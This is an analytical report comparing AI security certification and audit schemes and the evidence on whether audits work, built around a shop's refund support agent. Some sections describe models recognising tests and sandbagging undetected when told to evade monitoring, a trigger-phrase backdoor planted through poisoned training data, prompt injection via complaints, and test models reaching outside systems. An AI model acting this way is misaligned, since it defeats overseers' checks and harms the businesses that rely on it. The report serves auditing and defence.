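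A vendor can combine the methods by running a small fixed test every night. With 500 independent conversations, the test has a 99 per cent chance of revealing a new fault that affects 1 per cent of conversations. If the fault affects only 0.1 per cent, the test will miss it on about six nights out of ten. The vendor must also keep a record of the test itself. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) points out that fewer failures may mean that the system has improved, or only that someone changed the tool that detects failures or let the attack generator go out of date.

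### Models that recognise tests

All these tests assume that the agent behaves with a tester as it does with a shopper. Many models can tell the two situations apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76 per cent of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest was the best at this.

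Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. The evidence on that question is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers added or removed a model's reasoning about being tested. This changed how often the model took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most small effects on the answers in another, which used openly released reasoning models.

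*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. Forkast, a news site, reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found signs of evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. Counting a model's remarks about being tested probably underestimates this awareness, because Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 model does not always express it.

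A test can overstate a model's safety if the model behaves well because it detects the test, or understate it if the model acts recklessly because it treats the scenario as a simulation with no consequences. A clean result for the support agent is weaker evidence if the test complaints look artificial. Testers can copy the style of real complaints, including spelling mistakes, and connect the agent to a realistic copy of the shop's database.

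Records of real use also help, since they show how the model behaves with customers. Reading the model's displayed reasoning is less dependable. OpenAI reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. Forkast reports that monitoring only the model's actions worked better for Astra than for its predecessor.

### How much access assessors need

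An assessor with only query access can send the agent messages and observe what it does. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least this level of access, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. A developer's documents might describe a different version. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) explains what an assessor gains from greater access.

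| Access | What it allows | What an assessor might find |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and observing the results | The agent obeys an instruction in a complaint |
| The model's internal workings | Stronger attacks, further training of a copy, study of the model's calculations | A weakness that trial and error with text would probably miss |
| Internal records | Review of training data, code, past incidents and the developer's own tests | Planted forum posts, or a failed test that the developer never published |

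Poisoned training data shows why an assessor's level of access matters. Suppose an attacker has trained the model to approve a refund whenever it sees a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion such phrases, so an assessor limited to queries has almost no chance of guessing the right one. An assessor with the training data could search for odd phrases that recur next to approved refunds, though this might also fail.

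Access to a model's internal workings may also help auditors when the model recognises that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal calculations, which queries alone do not allow, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

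*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, 2026) proposes three levels of access for evaluating catastrophic risks, from queries with minimal information to full access to the model and comprehensive information. Charnock argues that wider access can reduce false negatives, where an evaluator fails to detect a dangerous ability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors meeting notes, decision logs and internal risk assessments, which could show that staff knew about a fault before the audit.

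The auditor of the support agent's vendor will rarely get that far. The vendor can give the auditor access to its own settings, logs and staff, but only query access to the developer's model, because that is all it has. The auditor can discover that the refund tool accepts any order number, but would have to rely on the developer, or on an auditor the developer has let in, to learn whether someone poisoned the model's training data.

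## How far do the schemes overlap, and what should a buyer ask for?

No auditor of the support agent's vendor examines every step from a shopper's message to a refund, so the shop has to combine evidence from several documents. These documents overlap a good deal on ordinary security but much less on how an agent behaves under attack.

| Scheme | Object assessed | Assessor | Issuer | Who attacks the AI? | What the public can see | Validity |
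|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The firm's answers about its controls | The firm; a language model can grade the answers | The Alliance lists the answers | Nobody | All the answers | Check the date of the entry |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Controls in the AI Controls Matrix, plus a management system or SOC 2 controls | Certification body or accountant | The assessor; the Alliance lists the result | The firm, if anyone; the assessor reviews its records | The answers and a registry entry | Depends on the underlying ISO certificate or SOC 2 report |
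| AIUC-1 | One AI agent and its vendor's safeguards | Accredited auditor, with AIUC as tester | AIUC | AIUC, at least every three months | Certificate or badge | 12 months |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Management system for AI | Certification body | Certification body | Nobody has to | Certificate | Three years, with yearly audits |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the vendor describes | Accountant | Accountant | Nobody, unless the vendor's own controls include it | Only what the vendor announces | No expiry date; a Type 2 report covers a past period, often 6 to 12 months |
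| HITRUST with AI requirements | An AI system and the IT around it | Outside assessor, then HITRUST | HITRUST | The firm, unless it chooses another kind of evaluation | Certificate | One or two years |

Buyers sometimes ask whether one of these schemes can replace another. Fini, a vendor of support agents, answers in *What is the AIUC-1 standard* that SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 apply to different things.

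### The Alliance's count of 247 controls

The Cloud Security Alliance has tried to measure the overlap by comparing its AI Controls Matrix with other standards and laws. For each of the matrix's 247 objectives, it graded whether the other text provides full, partial or no coverage. Bregkou gives the totals.

| Compared text | Fully covered | Partly covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 (Germany) | 210 | 34 | 3 |
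| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

AIC4 comes closest because, like the matrix, it adds AI requirements to a catalogue for cloud services. The Alliance expected the low figures for NIST's two documents, which are guidance on managing AI risks. Other catalogues, such as SP 800-53, cover the security of servers and buildings.

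AIUC-1 looks weak in this table mainly because it deliberately leaves out 97 of the 104 objectives it doesn't cover. AIUC leaves matters such as physical security, staff, laptops and business continuity to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 so that vendors don't have to prove them twice. Of the 150 objectives outside those 97, AIUC-1 covers 70 fully, 73 partly and 7 not at all.

The second calculation is valid only for a vendor that holds a suitable companion certificate, and that certificate may have gaps too. Business continuity falls mainly under SOC 2's availability category, which a vendor can leave out of its report. A vendor with AIUC-1 and a SOC 2 report covering only security might therefore not have shown anyone how it would restore the agent after a data centre fire.

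Bregkou names five of the seven remaining gaps. AIUC-1 lacks the matrix's objectives on safe formats for model files, the relevance of training data, rehearsals for AI incidents, and a list of the components in a service. The fifth gap is surprising because it concerns prompt injection, which AIUC tests for. The Alliance's objective is titled Prompt Differentiation, which suggests that a firm must build a way to separate its own instructions from outside text. An agent could pass AIUC's tests without this separation if the model resisted the attacks on its own.

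### How could ISO/IEC 42001 cover 145 of them?

The figure of 145 is hard to believe at first sight. ISO/IEC 42001 has 38 controls, and most concern how an organisation governs its AI. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* lists the objectives in the previous version of the matrix by title, and 36 of them concern either data centres (15) or encryption and keys (21). The Alliance found only five objectives in the matrix that ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover at all. Even if all five were among those 36, the standard would have to match at least 31 of them in part, including objectives on subjects such as cabling and the replacement of old keys. Yet according to the consultancy StackAware, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit need not examine physical controls and can take place entirely online.

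The likely explanation is that the Alliance also counted the ISO standards on information security. Its *AICM to ISO 42001 Mapping*, a draft opened for comment in 2025, compares the matrix with ISO/IEC 42001 "complemented by" ISO/IEC 27001 and the guide to its controls, ISO/IEC 27002. Reavis (2025), in *Announcing the AI Controls Matrix and ISO/IEC 42001 Mapping*, describes the two information security standards a little differently, as pointers to controls that may close partial gaps. On his description, the grades might come from ISO/IEC 42001 alone, but then the matches on cabling and keys would be very hard to explain.

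Two other comparisons also suggest that the 145 partly reflects ISO/IEC 27001. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches passages in its AI Risk Management Framework to passages in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. For example, it pairs NIST's advice on deciding how much risk management a firm needs with the ISO clauses on assessing and treating AI risks. The crosswalk does not grade how well the passages match, but two documents that overlap this much should not produce results as far apart as 18 and 145 when measured against the same matrix.

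The second comparison uses NIST's general security catalogue, SP 800-53. Open Security Architecture, a project that publishes free security designs, estimates that SP 800-53 covers 74.4 per cent of the average objective in the matrix. In a separate analysis, it estimates that SP 800-53 covers 53.0 per cent of ISO/IEC 42001, with no item fully covered. If these estimates are roughly right, the matrix has more in common with ordinary security than ISO/IEC 42001 does. But they are only rough, and several explanations in the first analysis do not fit their objectives. For example, the entry for AI Sandboxing discusses red teaming, and the entry for Source Code Management discusses monitoring a system in use.

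A vendor that holds only ISO/IEC 42001 should therefore not tell customers that it has covered 145 of the Alliance's controls. A vendor with both ISO certificates has better grounds for that claim if its ISO/IEC 27001 statement of applicability includes the relevant controls.

### Limits of the comparison

The Cloud Security Alliance measured other schemes against its own catalogue, the AICM, and it benefits when the comparison shows gaps that the catalogue can fill. The stated purpose of its *AICM to AIUC-1 Mapping* is to help firms with an AIUC-1 certificate meet the AICM as well. This interest does not make the grades wrong. The Alliance has had a written method for such comparisons since *Methodology for the Mapping of the Cloud Controls Matrix* (Chin, 2018), which describes how volunteers and outside organisations produced the earlier ones. It also opened both drafts to comment. But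 the choice of catalogue as the baseline affects the result even if every grade is accurate.

The gaps found depend heavily on what a scheme is compared with. OWASP's *AIUC-1: Crosswalks OWASP Top 10 For Agentic Applications* (2026) compares AIUC-1 with OWASP's own list of ten risks from AI agents and identifies eight areas where the scheme may need new or expanded requirements. They include the identity of agents, containment while they run, and proof of where components come from. Only the last clearly resembles one of the gaps that Bregkou names, so a vendor that closed the Alliance's seven gaps could still have most of OWASP's eight.

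The comparison also shows only how much of the matrix AIUC-1 covers, not how much of AIUC-1 the matrix covers, so AIUC's quarterly attacks count only towards the objectives they match. Comparing in the other direction can give a different result. *AI governance*, from The Art of Service, a seller of compliance materials, estimates that a firm with ISO/IEC 42001 has evidence for 17 of 43 requirements in the EU AI Act (40 per cent), while a firm that complies with the Act has evidence for 22 of 38 requirements in the standard (58 per cent). The exact numbers deserve little weight unless we know how the company reached them, but any two texts of different breadth will produce this kind of asymmetry.

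A requirement marked "partly covered" may match almost entirely or hardly at all. Secure Controls Framework's *NIST IR 8477-Based Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) uses a more precise method to compare ISO/IEC 42001 with another large catalogue. It distinguishes five relations: two requirements can be equal, one can contain the other or fit inside it, they can overlap, or they can have nothing in common. This is more useful to a firm than a partial match, because a firm whose existing control contains the new requirement has nothing to add.

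The totals also give every objective the same weight. A vendor could meet 246 of the 247 and lack only the filter on shoppers' complaints. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *The CSA CCM MAPPING SCOPE* describes a different approach to the Alliance's older cloud matrix. The Center left out controls that consist mainly of policies and matched the technical ones to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods. A shop could use a similar study of the AI matrix to see which controls help block a planted instruction.

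All these comparisons are between texts, so a full match does not show how strictly any vendor applies the control. The texts also change. Bregkou published the AIUC-1 figures on 14 July 2026, one day before AIUC released the next version of the standard.

### Combining audits

Firms can use the overlap to save work. The two ISO standards share a structure, as BSI (2026) notes, so a firm can run one programme of internal audits and management reviews for both. Schellman's *From Cloud Security to AI Assurance* (2025) suggests using the Alliance's mapping as an internal checklist for ISO/IEC 42001, running a mock audit from it, and filing policies, logs and reports under each matched control. When the auditor asks who approved the last release of the support agent, the vendor can produce a record it already filed for another scheme.

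Reused evidence must still cover the period and systems that the new audit examines. A list of employees who left between January and June can't support a SOC 2 report on the following twelve months, and a test of the model developer's research servers can't support a certificate for the vendor's agent. Results of test attacks on the agent are the hardest evidence to get from an older audit, because ordinary security audits do not produce them.

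When auditors reuse evidence, several documents may rest on the same test. Suppose the vendor's auditors all check the same 25 former employees and find that the vendor closed their accounts promptly. That sample may support an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report and a Level 2 listing, but it gives the shop only one piece of evidence that the vendor closes old accounts. If the shop already has the SOC 2 report, it will usually learn more from an AIUC-1 report than from another certificate about logins.

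Using one firm for several audits has a similar drawback. BSI, for example, now offers both AIUC agent certification and assessments of biometric systems under the EU AI Act. A vendor that needs both may save time by explaining its product once, but a mistaken assumption by the assessor could then affect both results.

### Time and cost

An AIUC-1 certificate can take only a few weeks, but schemes that require a record of past operation take much longer. GSDC's *ISO 42001 Compliance Toolkit* sets out a twelve-month plan for ISO/IEC 42001: two months to lay the foundations, four to build the management system, three to operate it and three for certification. A firm with ISO/IEC 27001 should need less time because it already has many of the necessary processes.

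SOC 2 can take longer still, as the timetable in Neuroscale's *Compliance Frameworks* shows. The company's Type 1 report describes its controls as of 8 May 2026. The Type 2 period runs from 1 August 2026 to 1 August 2027. The auditors start fieldwork in August 2027, and the report should follow in the next quarter. A customer that wants to know whether the controls worked over time will have to wait until late 2027, about a year and a half after the Type 1 date.

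Reliable cost figures are scarce. GSDC estimates costs by size of organisation, but it sells products in this market and cites no data for its estimates. A firm comparing quotations should at least include the cost of later years, because a SOC 2 audit, according to StackAware, essentially starts again every year, while the yearly follow-up audits for ISO/IEC 42001 are smaller.

### What the support agent's documents answer

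Suppose the vendor sends the shop a SOC 2 Type 2 report on security and an AIUC-1 report on the refund agent. The model developer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and has published its answers to the AI-CAIQ. The cloud host has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. This is a good set of documents, better than many small shops will get.

| Question | Vendor | Model developer | Cloud host | Still unanswered |
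|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could shoppers' data leak? | SOC 2: who can open the records; AIUC-1: safeguards against showing them to another shopper | AI-CAIQ: what it claims about storage and access | SOC 2: how it separates customers' data | Whether the developer keeps this vendor's conversations |
| Can a planted instruction fool the agent? | AIUC-1: results of the attacks | AI-CAIQ: what it claims about the model's defences | Nothing useful | Attacks that nobody has tried |
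| Will it make mistaken refunds? | AIUC-1: limits, logs and tests of the refund tool | Nothing about this shop's rules | Nothing useful | How often it errs on this shop's complaints |
| What if the model changes? | SOC 2: approval of the vendor's own changes; AIUC-1: the latest retest | ISO/IEC 42001: it has a process for managing AI | Nothing about the model | What happens between a change and the next retest |

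The documents are strongest on data leakage, because ordinary security schemes have dealt with it for years. The shop may still have trouble getting the host's report. Unless, a software vendor that runs on AWS, relies on AWS's certificates but says in *Certifications* that it cannot pass the SOC reports on to third parties. The shop could ask the vendor what it found when it read the host's report, and whether it has set up the controls that the host expects of its customers. The best evidence about the developer is probably a contract clause. Some developers agree to "zero data retention", which Fin defines as not storing prompts and outputs after sending the response. The shop can ask to see that clause.

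The AIUC-1 report matters most for prompt injection. Fin says that certified companies receive a full report of the test results along with a certificate and a badge, so the vendor has a report it can show the shop. The shop should check how many attacks the testers tried, how many succeeded before repairs, and whether the testers changed their attacks after seeing the agent's response. The developer's ISO certificate is little help here, and its AI-CAIQ answers are its own claims. The host's documents are irrelevant because its servers transmit malicious complaints the same way as honest ones.

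Mistaken refunds can happen without an attacker. The vendor's SOC 2 report covers only security, so the accountant did not consider processing integrity, the category most relevant to such mistakes. The AIUC-1 report should show that a daily limit works, but neither the developer nor AIUC knows how generous this shop is with refunds for damaged goods.

The shop can find this out itself by giving the agent 1,000 old complaints, with the payment tool disconnected, and comparing its decisions with the staff's. If the agent wrongly approves eight refunds averaging 60 dollars, the shop can expect to lose about 48,000 dollars for every 100,000 similar complaints. That may be cheaper than employing people to read them all, but the shop should know the figure before it signs and settle in the contract who pays for such mistakes.

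None of the documents fully covers model changes. The SOC 2 report shows whether the vendor's managers approve the vendor's own changes, but a change by the developer may go untested until AIUC's next quarterly attacks, and the developer's certificate does not guarantee that the vendor will be warned. The shop can ask for a contract that requires the vendor to pass on notices of model changes, rerun a fixed set of tests before switching, and record the model version behind every refund.

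### Checks on any certificate

The shop can apply the same checks to almost any certificate or report:

1. Match the company, product and tools in the document with those in the contract.
2. Find the firm's role. According to ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025), the audit must identify whether the client is an AI provider, developer or user. A vendor certified only as a user may have shown how its staff work with AI, and nothing about the agent it sells.
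3. Note the edition. Unless, for example, cites an AWS certificate for the 2013 version of ISO/IEC 27001, which the 2022 version has replaced. For AIUC-1, ask for the quarterly release.
4. Look at the dates, and ask the vendor to state in writing what has changed since the audit ended.
5. Confirm the certificate with the issuer, and find out who accredited the assessor.
6. List the suppliers that the audit left out and the controls that it expects the customer to operate.
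7. Separate tests from documents. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, warns that documentation alone can satisfy some AIUC-1 requirements on safety and society.
8. Read the exceptions and failed tests, and ask for proof of the repairs.

If a small vendor has no certificate, the shop can ask it the relevant questions from the AI-CAIQ, which the Cloud Security Alliance also offers for evaluating suppliers, and request one recent record to support each "yes".

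## Do security certificates predict or improve security?

Checking a certificate's scope, dates and issuer is worthwhile only if certified firms are safer than others. A researcher could test this by following certified and uncertified AI systems for several years and counting security incidents, but the AI schemes are too new to have much of a record. ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, and AIUC-1 and STAR for AI both began in 2025. HITRUST publishes breach rates, but mostly for ordinary IT. The most useful measurements come from websites, office computers and factories, not AI systems.

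A certificate can predict security without improving it. Suppose only careful vendors apply, and they pass without changing anything. Buyers could sensibly prefer certified vendors because of this selection effect, but a government that required every vendor to get certified might gain very little. If weak vendors apply instead, because they need to reassure customers, the audit may improve their security but still leave it below average. Buyers who rely on the certificate will then choose worse vendors.

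### Website seals

In the 2000s, many websites paid for a "trust" seal, a badge meant to show that they handled personal data properly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked two such seals across about half a million popular websites. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the sites' programs on separate virtual computers to look for spyware.

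| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe had certified about 17 of every 10,000 trustworthy sites and 38 of every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so its seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious. The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

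TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves and charged them up to 7,999 dollars a year. It had revoked two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to require a change from a member. Edelman found no untrustworthy sites among the 28 it had certified by January 1998. By January 2006, the list was much longer and 3.4 per cent of the sites on it were untrustworthy. He had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, but the trend fits his explanation that doubtful sites joined to benefit from the reputation that reputable early members had built.

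BBBOnLine evaluated its applicants in more detail and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members look better in the table, but this could be luck, because a group of 287 sites no better than the others would have contained three or fewer untrustworthy sites about 7 per cent of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine is negative, but it is also too imprecise to rely on. The stricter checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and had a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

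TRUSTe (2006) rejected the criticism, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both sides could be right. TRUSTe might have improved a site by making it disclose that it shared email addresses with advertisers, yet the site could still have sent new members hundreds of messages a week. TRUSTe's rules did not limit the number of messages, whereas SiteAdvisor counted them. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users cared about such behaviour whatever the rules said.

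Audits for ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 are much more thorough than TRUSTe's checks, so their results won't necessarily be as bad. The closest parallel to TRUSTe is Level 1 of STAR for AI, where vendors also assess themselves but have to publish their answers.

### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The figures for Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, are more encouraging. The scheme requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, a firm completes a self-assessment and a certification body reviews it. At the higher level, assessors also test a sample of the firm's systems.

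Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) cites a figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showing that, in 2022, certified organisations made 80 per cent fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC later put the difference at 92 per cent, using data from the company that provides the free insurance included with certification. In a speech on the scheme's tenth anniversary, a UK government minister cited the 92 per cent figure and said "we can now prove" that the scheme improves security. A UK government press release also described the drop in claims as "proving it works".

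The figures do not prove that certification reduces claims. Imagine 1,000 certified firms, all with IT staff, that make four claims in a year. Another 1,000 firms are uncertified and make 20 claims, so the certified firms make 80 per cent fewer. But 500 of the uncertified firms have no IT staff, and they account for 18 of the 20 claims. The other 500 have IT staff and make two claims, the same rate as the certified firms, so the whole difference comes from having IT staff.

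Users surveyed by Pye Tait Consulting thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the certificate, though Pye Tait suspects some were overconfident. This gives some reason to worry that certified firms would have been more secure anyway. However, 35 per cent first became certified mainly because government contracts required it, so many did not seek certification out of special concern for security. Even these firms may differ from others, since a company that can win government work may be better run in general.

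The evaluation could not determine whether the certificate improves security, because it did not measure attacks. Attacks may be rare at any one firm, and victims are often reluctant to disclose them. The evaluators instead surveyed 606 current or former users and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. They distributed the users' survey largely through certification bodies, so that sample was not random. Of the users, 82 per cent were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, but organisations without the certificate were about as confident in their own security. The evaluators had considered following firms from before certification until at least a year afterwards, which would have been more informative, but they needed results sooner.

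The minister's claim about suppliers looks even weaker. She said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation, which the government published the same day, only 8 per cent of users who managed suppliers' risks this way had noticed a reduction, while 35 per cent had not and 57 per cent could not tell. The minister may have had other data, but the survey does little to support her claim.

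The best reason to believe that Cyber Essentials improves security is that its controls work. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which the controls dealt with 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none when the controls were absent. Some users also said that certification had revealed weaknesses they had not known about. A firm that installs missing updates to get its certificate will probably suffer fewer common attacks, but nobody can tell from the claims figures how many fewer. The government could find out by offering free certificates to a random half of interested firms and comparing their claims with those of the other half.

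AI agents have no set of controls against planted instructions as dependable as basic security measures such as software updates, because adaptive attacks have defeated most of the published defences that researchers tested. A certificate that requires one of these defences may therefore improve security much less than one that requires software updates.

### ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches

The evidence on ISO/IEC 27001 is less direct. Several studies have measured how share prices react when companies announce that they have been certified. A rise would show that investors value the certificate, perhaps because it wins contracts, but not that the company suffers fewer breaches.

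PECB, a certification company, pointed out that no certified firm had suffered one of the largest data breaches of 2014 and 2015. This is weak evidence that certification improves security, because few firms were certified. PECB itself puts the number of certificates worldwide at about 24,000 for 2014. If one in 100 firms large enough to appear on such a list held a certificate, and the certificate had no effect, a list of 20 breaches would still contain no certified firm 82 per cent of the time.

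In Pye Tait Consulting's survey, 42 per cent of the 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. With so few organisations, the true share could easily be 30 or 55 per cent. These organisations may also have had good reasons for leaving out some controls, because ISO/IEC 27001 lets a firm select controls to suit its risks. Still, a buyer should not assume that a firm with a certified management system has all the basic technical protections.

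### When a certified company has an incident

A single incident is also weak evidence that certification doesn't work. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models under test had reached outside systems, which in OpenAI's case belonged to Hugging Face. Both companies appear in the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR registry, but that alone doesn't make these incidents failures of certification.

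They count as failures only if an assessment covered the environments where the tests ran. OpenAI's entry in the registry is a self-assessment of products for customers. It does not list internal test environments, and no auditor had certified anything in it. Anthropic's entry is an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company could reasonably include the testing of new models in the scope of such a certificate, or certify only the management of its released products. Whether the certificate covers testing depends on how its scope is worded.

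So neither incident shows that a certificate failed. If a certificate's scope did include the test environments, the next question would be what the auditor examined there. The incident would reflect worse on an auditor who had accepted a written policy on isolating tests than on one who had checked the isolation six months before the incident and found it sound.

The incidents also show how hard it would be to compile fair statistics on AI developers. HITRUST's counting rule would leave an incident in an uncertified test environment out of a developer's record. If researchers instead counted every incident at a certified company, they would blame the certificate for incidents in systems that no assessor had seen. They would also have to count harm to outsiders, because a developer whose model breaks into another company may not lose any data of its own.

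### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Even a well-chosen scope is of little use if the auditor reports what the client wants to hear. Gujarat, an industrial state in India, has required yearly pollution audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. The factories chose and paid their auditors, although auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The usual price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

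Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 factories and randomly chose about half for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
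- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old arrangement, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the legal limit. The changes cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more truthfully when the factory was not paying them. The improvement is therefore unlikely to have come simply from the experiment attracting more honest auditors.

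The factories then polluted less because the regulator acted on the better audits. Average emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary between factories. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

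The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated factories got all of them together. Reports became more accurate when the bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Higher fees alone might have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money and still skipped the measurements. Random checks alone would have left auditors with a reason to be lenient, because lenient auditors get hired again. The researchers tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. They also warned that the engineers might start colluding with auditors if the scheme ran longer.

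### What carries over to AI

AI vendors usually choose and pay their auditors too, so the conflict of interest is much the same. Some of the checks would also be easy to apply to AI systems. A second auditor could confirm that the support agent's payment service rejects refunds above the daily limit, or select another 25 changes to the agent's instructions and check whether each was approved. These questions have clear answers, so an auditor who misreported them would have trouble explaining why.

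Test attacks are harder to repeat than the measurements in Gujarat, where engineers could measure the same chemicals at the same outlet with the same equipment. If one laboratory fools the support agent in 2 of 500 attempts and another does so in 30 of 500, the first may have been lenient, the second may have had better attackers, or the model may have changed in between. The vendor could reduce this doubt by keeping the tested version available for a month, so that a second laboratory could rerun the original attacks and then try its own. The first report would be in doubt if rerunning the original attacks gave very different results. If the second laboratory's own attacks succeeded more often, the difference would show how much the first laboratory had missed.

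Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a factory. A vendor that does badly in a voluntary audit may lose customers, but only if they see the result. The vendor can also abandon the certificate or move to an easier scheme. Each year, about 30 per cent of the factories in the experiment submitted no audit report, despite their legal duty.

SOC 2 reports have some of the weaknesses of the old system in Gujarat. The vendor hires the accountant, and a low price may leave little time for testing. The accountant may also produce a templated report, reusing nearly the same description and tests for every client. For example, a report on the support agent's vendor might describe visitor badges at an office even though the vendor's staff all work from home. Only a buyer who already knows the vendor is likely to spot such a mistake, because the report otherwise looks complete and professional.

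In peer review, one accounting firm examines another's work. The AICPA's plan to follow up more closely on these reviews suggests it saw a need for more scrutiny. Peer reviewers mainly examine how the auditor did and documented the work. The engineers in Gujarat went back to the factory and measured again, which is a much better way to catch an auditor who has invented a reading. The AICPA could similarly have a second accountant repeat a few tests at a random sample of vendors.

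### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

Several US proposals would have governments license private organisations to verify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require the largest developers to hire one, and Connecticut plans a pilot with up to five verifiers. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters argue that officials understand frontier AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules can't keep pace with it. Supporters also argue that private verifiers are closer to the technology and that competition should push them to improve their standards.

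The article objects that developers would typically choose and pay these verifiers. Evidence from Gujarat and TRUSTe supports this objection. Competition improves standards only if customers want strict ones, but factories in Gujarat wanted cheap, favourable reports, and auditors competed to supply them. A developer that needs a certificate to stay in business may want the same.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays the auditor? | What can a careless auditor lose? |
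|---|---|---|---|
| Most AI certificates today | The vendor | The vendor | Reputation, and sometimes accreditation |
| Assigned auditors, as in Gujarat | An outside body | A central fund | Bonuses and future assignments |
| Liability for auditors | The vendor | The vendor | Damages, if a court finds negligence |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, if it wants an audit | The insurer, out of the premium | The insurer's business |

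Assigning auditors has the strongest experimental support. A scheme owner such as the Cloud Security Alliance could collect a standard fee from every vendor and assign the auditors itself, without waiting for a new law. It would have to match auditors to systems they understand, since an expert in medical imaging may be a poor judge of an AI agent that handles refunds. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields, where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business. The main obstacle is that the scheme owner also wants customers, and a vendor that dislikes its assigned auditor can go to a competing scheme that lets it choose.

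Closer oversight of auditors is easier to introduce because it leaves the market as it is, and California has taken this approach with its register. Gujarat also had limits on repeat audits and penalties for false reports, but they achieved little while nobody checked the readings. An overseer of AI auditors would need the money and technical staff to repeat some of their tests. If it only checks qualifications and reads reports, it will mostly catch careless paperwork.

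Edelman favours making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they fail to take reasonable care. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, so it could collect a fee for a bad decision and leave others with the loss. If a court could order an auditor to repay a shop for fraudulent refunds issued by an AI agent, the auditor would have more reason to test the agent properly before approving it. But lawsuits are slow, and similar ones against rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results. The shop would also have to show that a competent auditor would have found the fault, which is difficult when the fault is triggered by a prompt nobody had thought to try. Edelman also suggests that regulators publish complaints about certified sites. This would cost much less than lawsuits and could also apply to AI agents.

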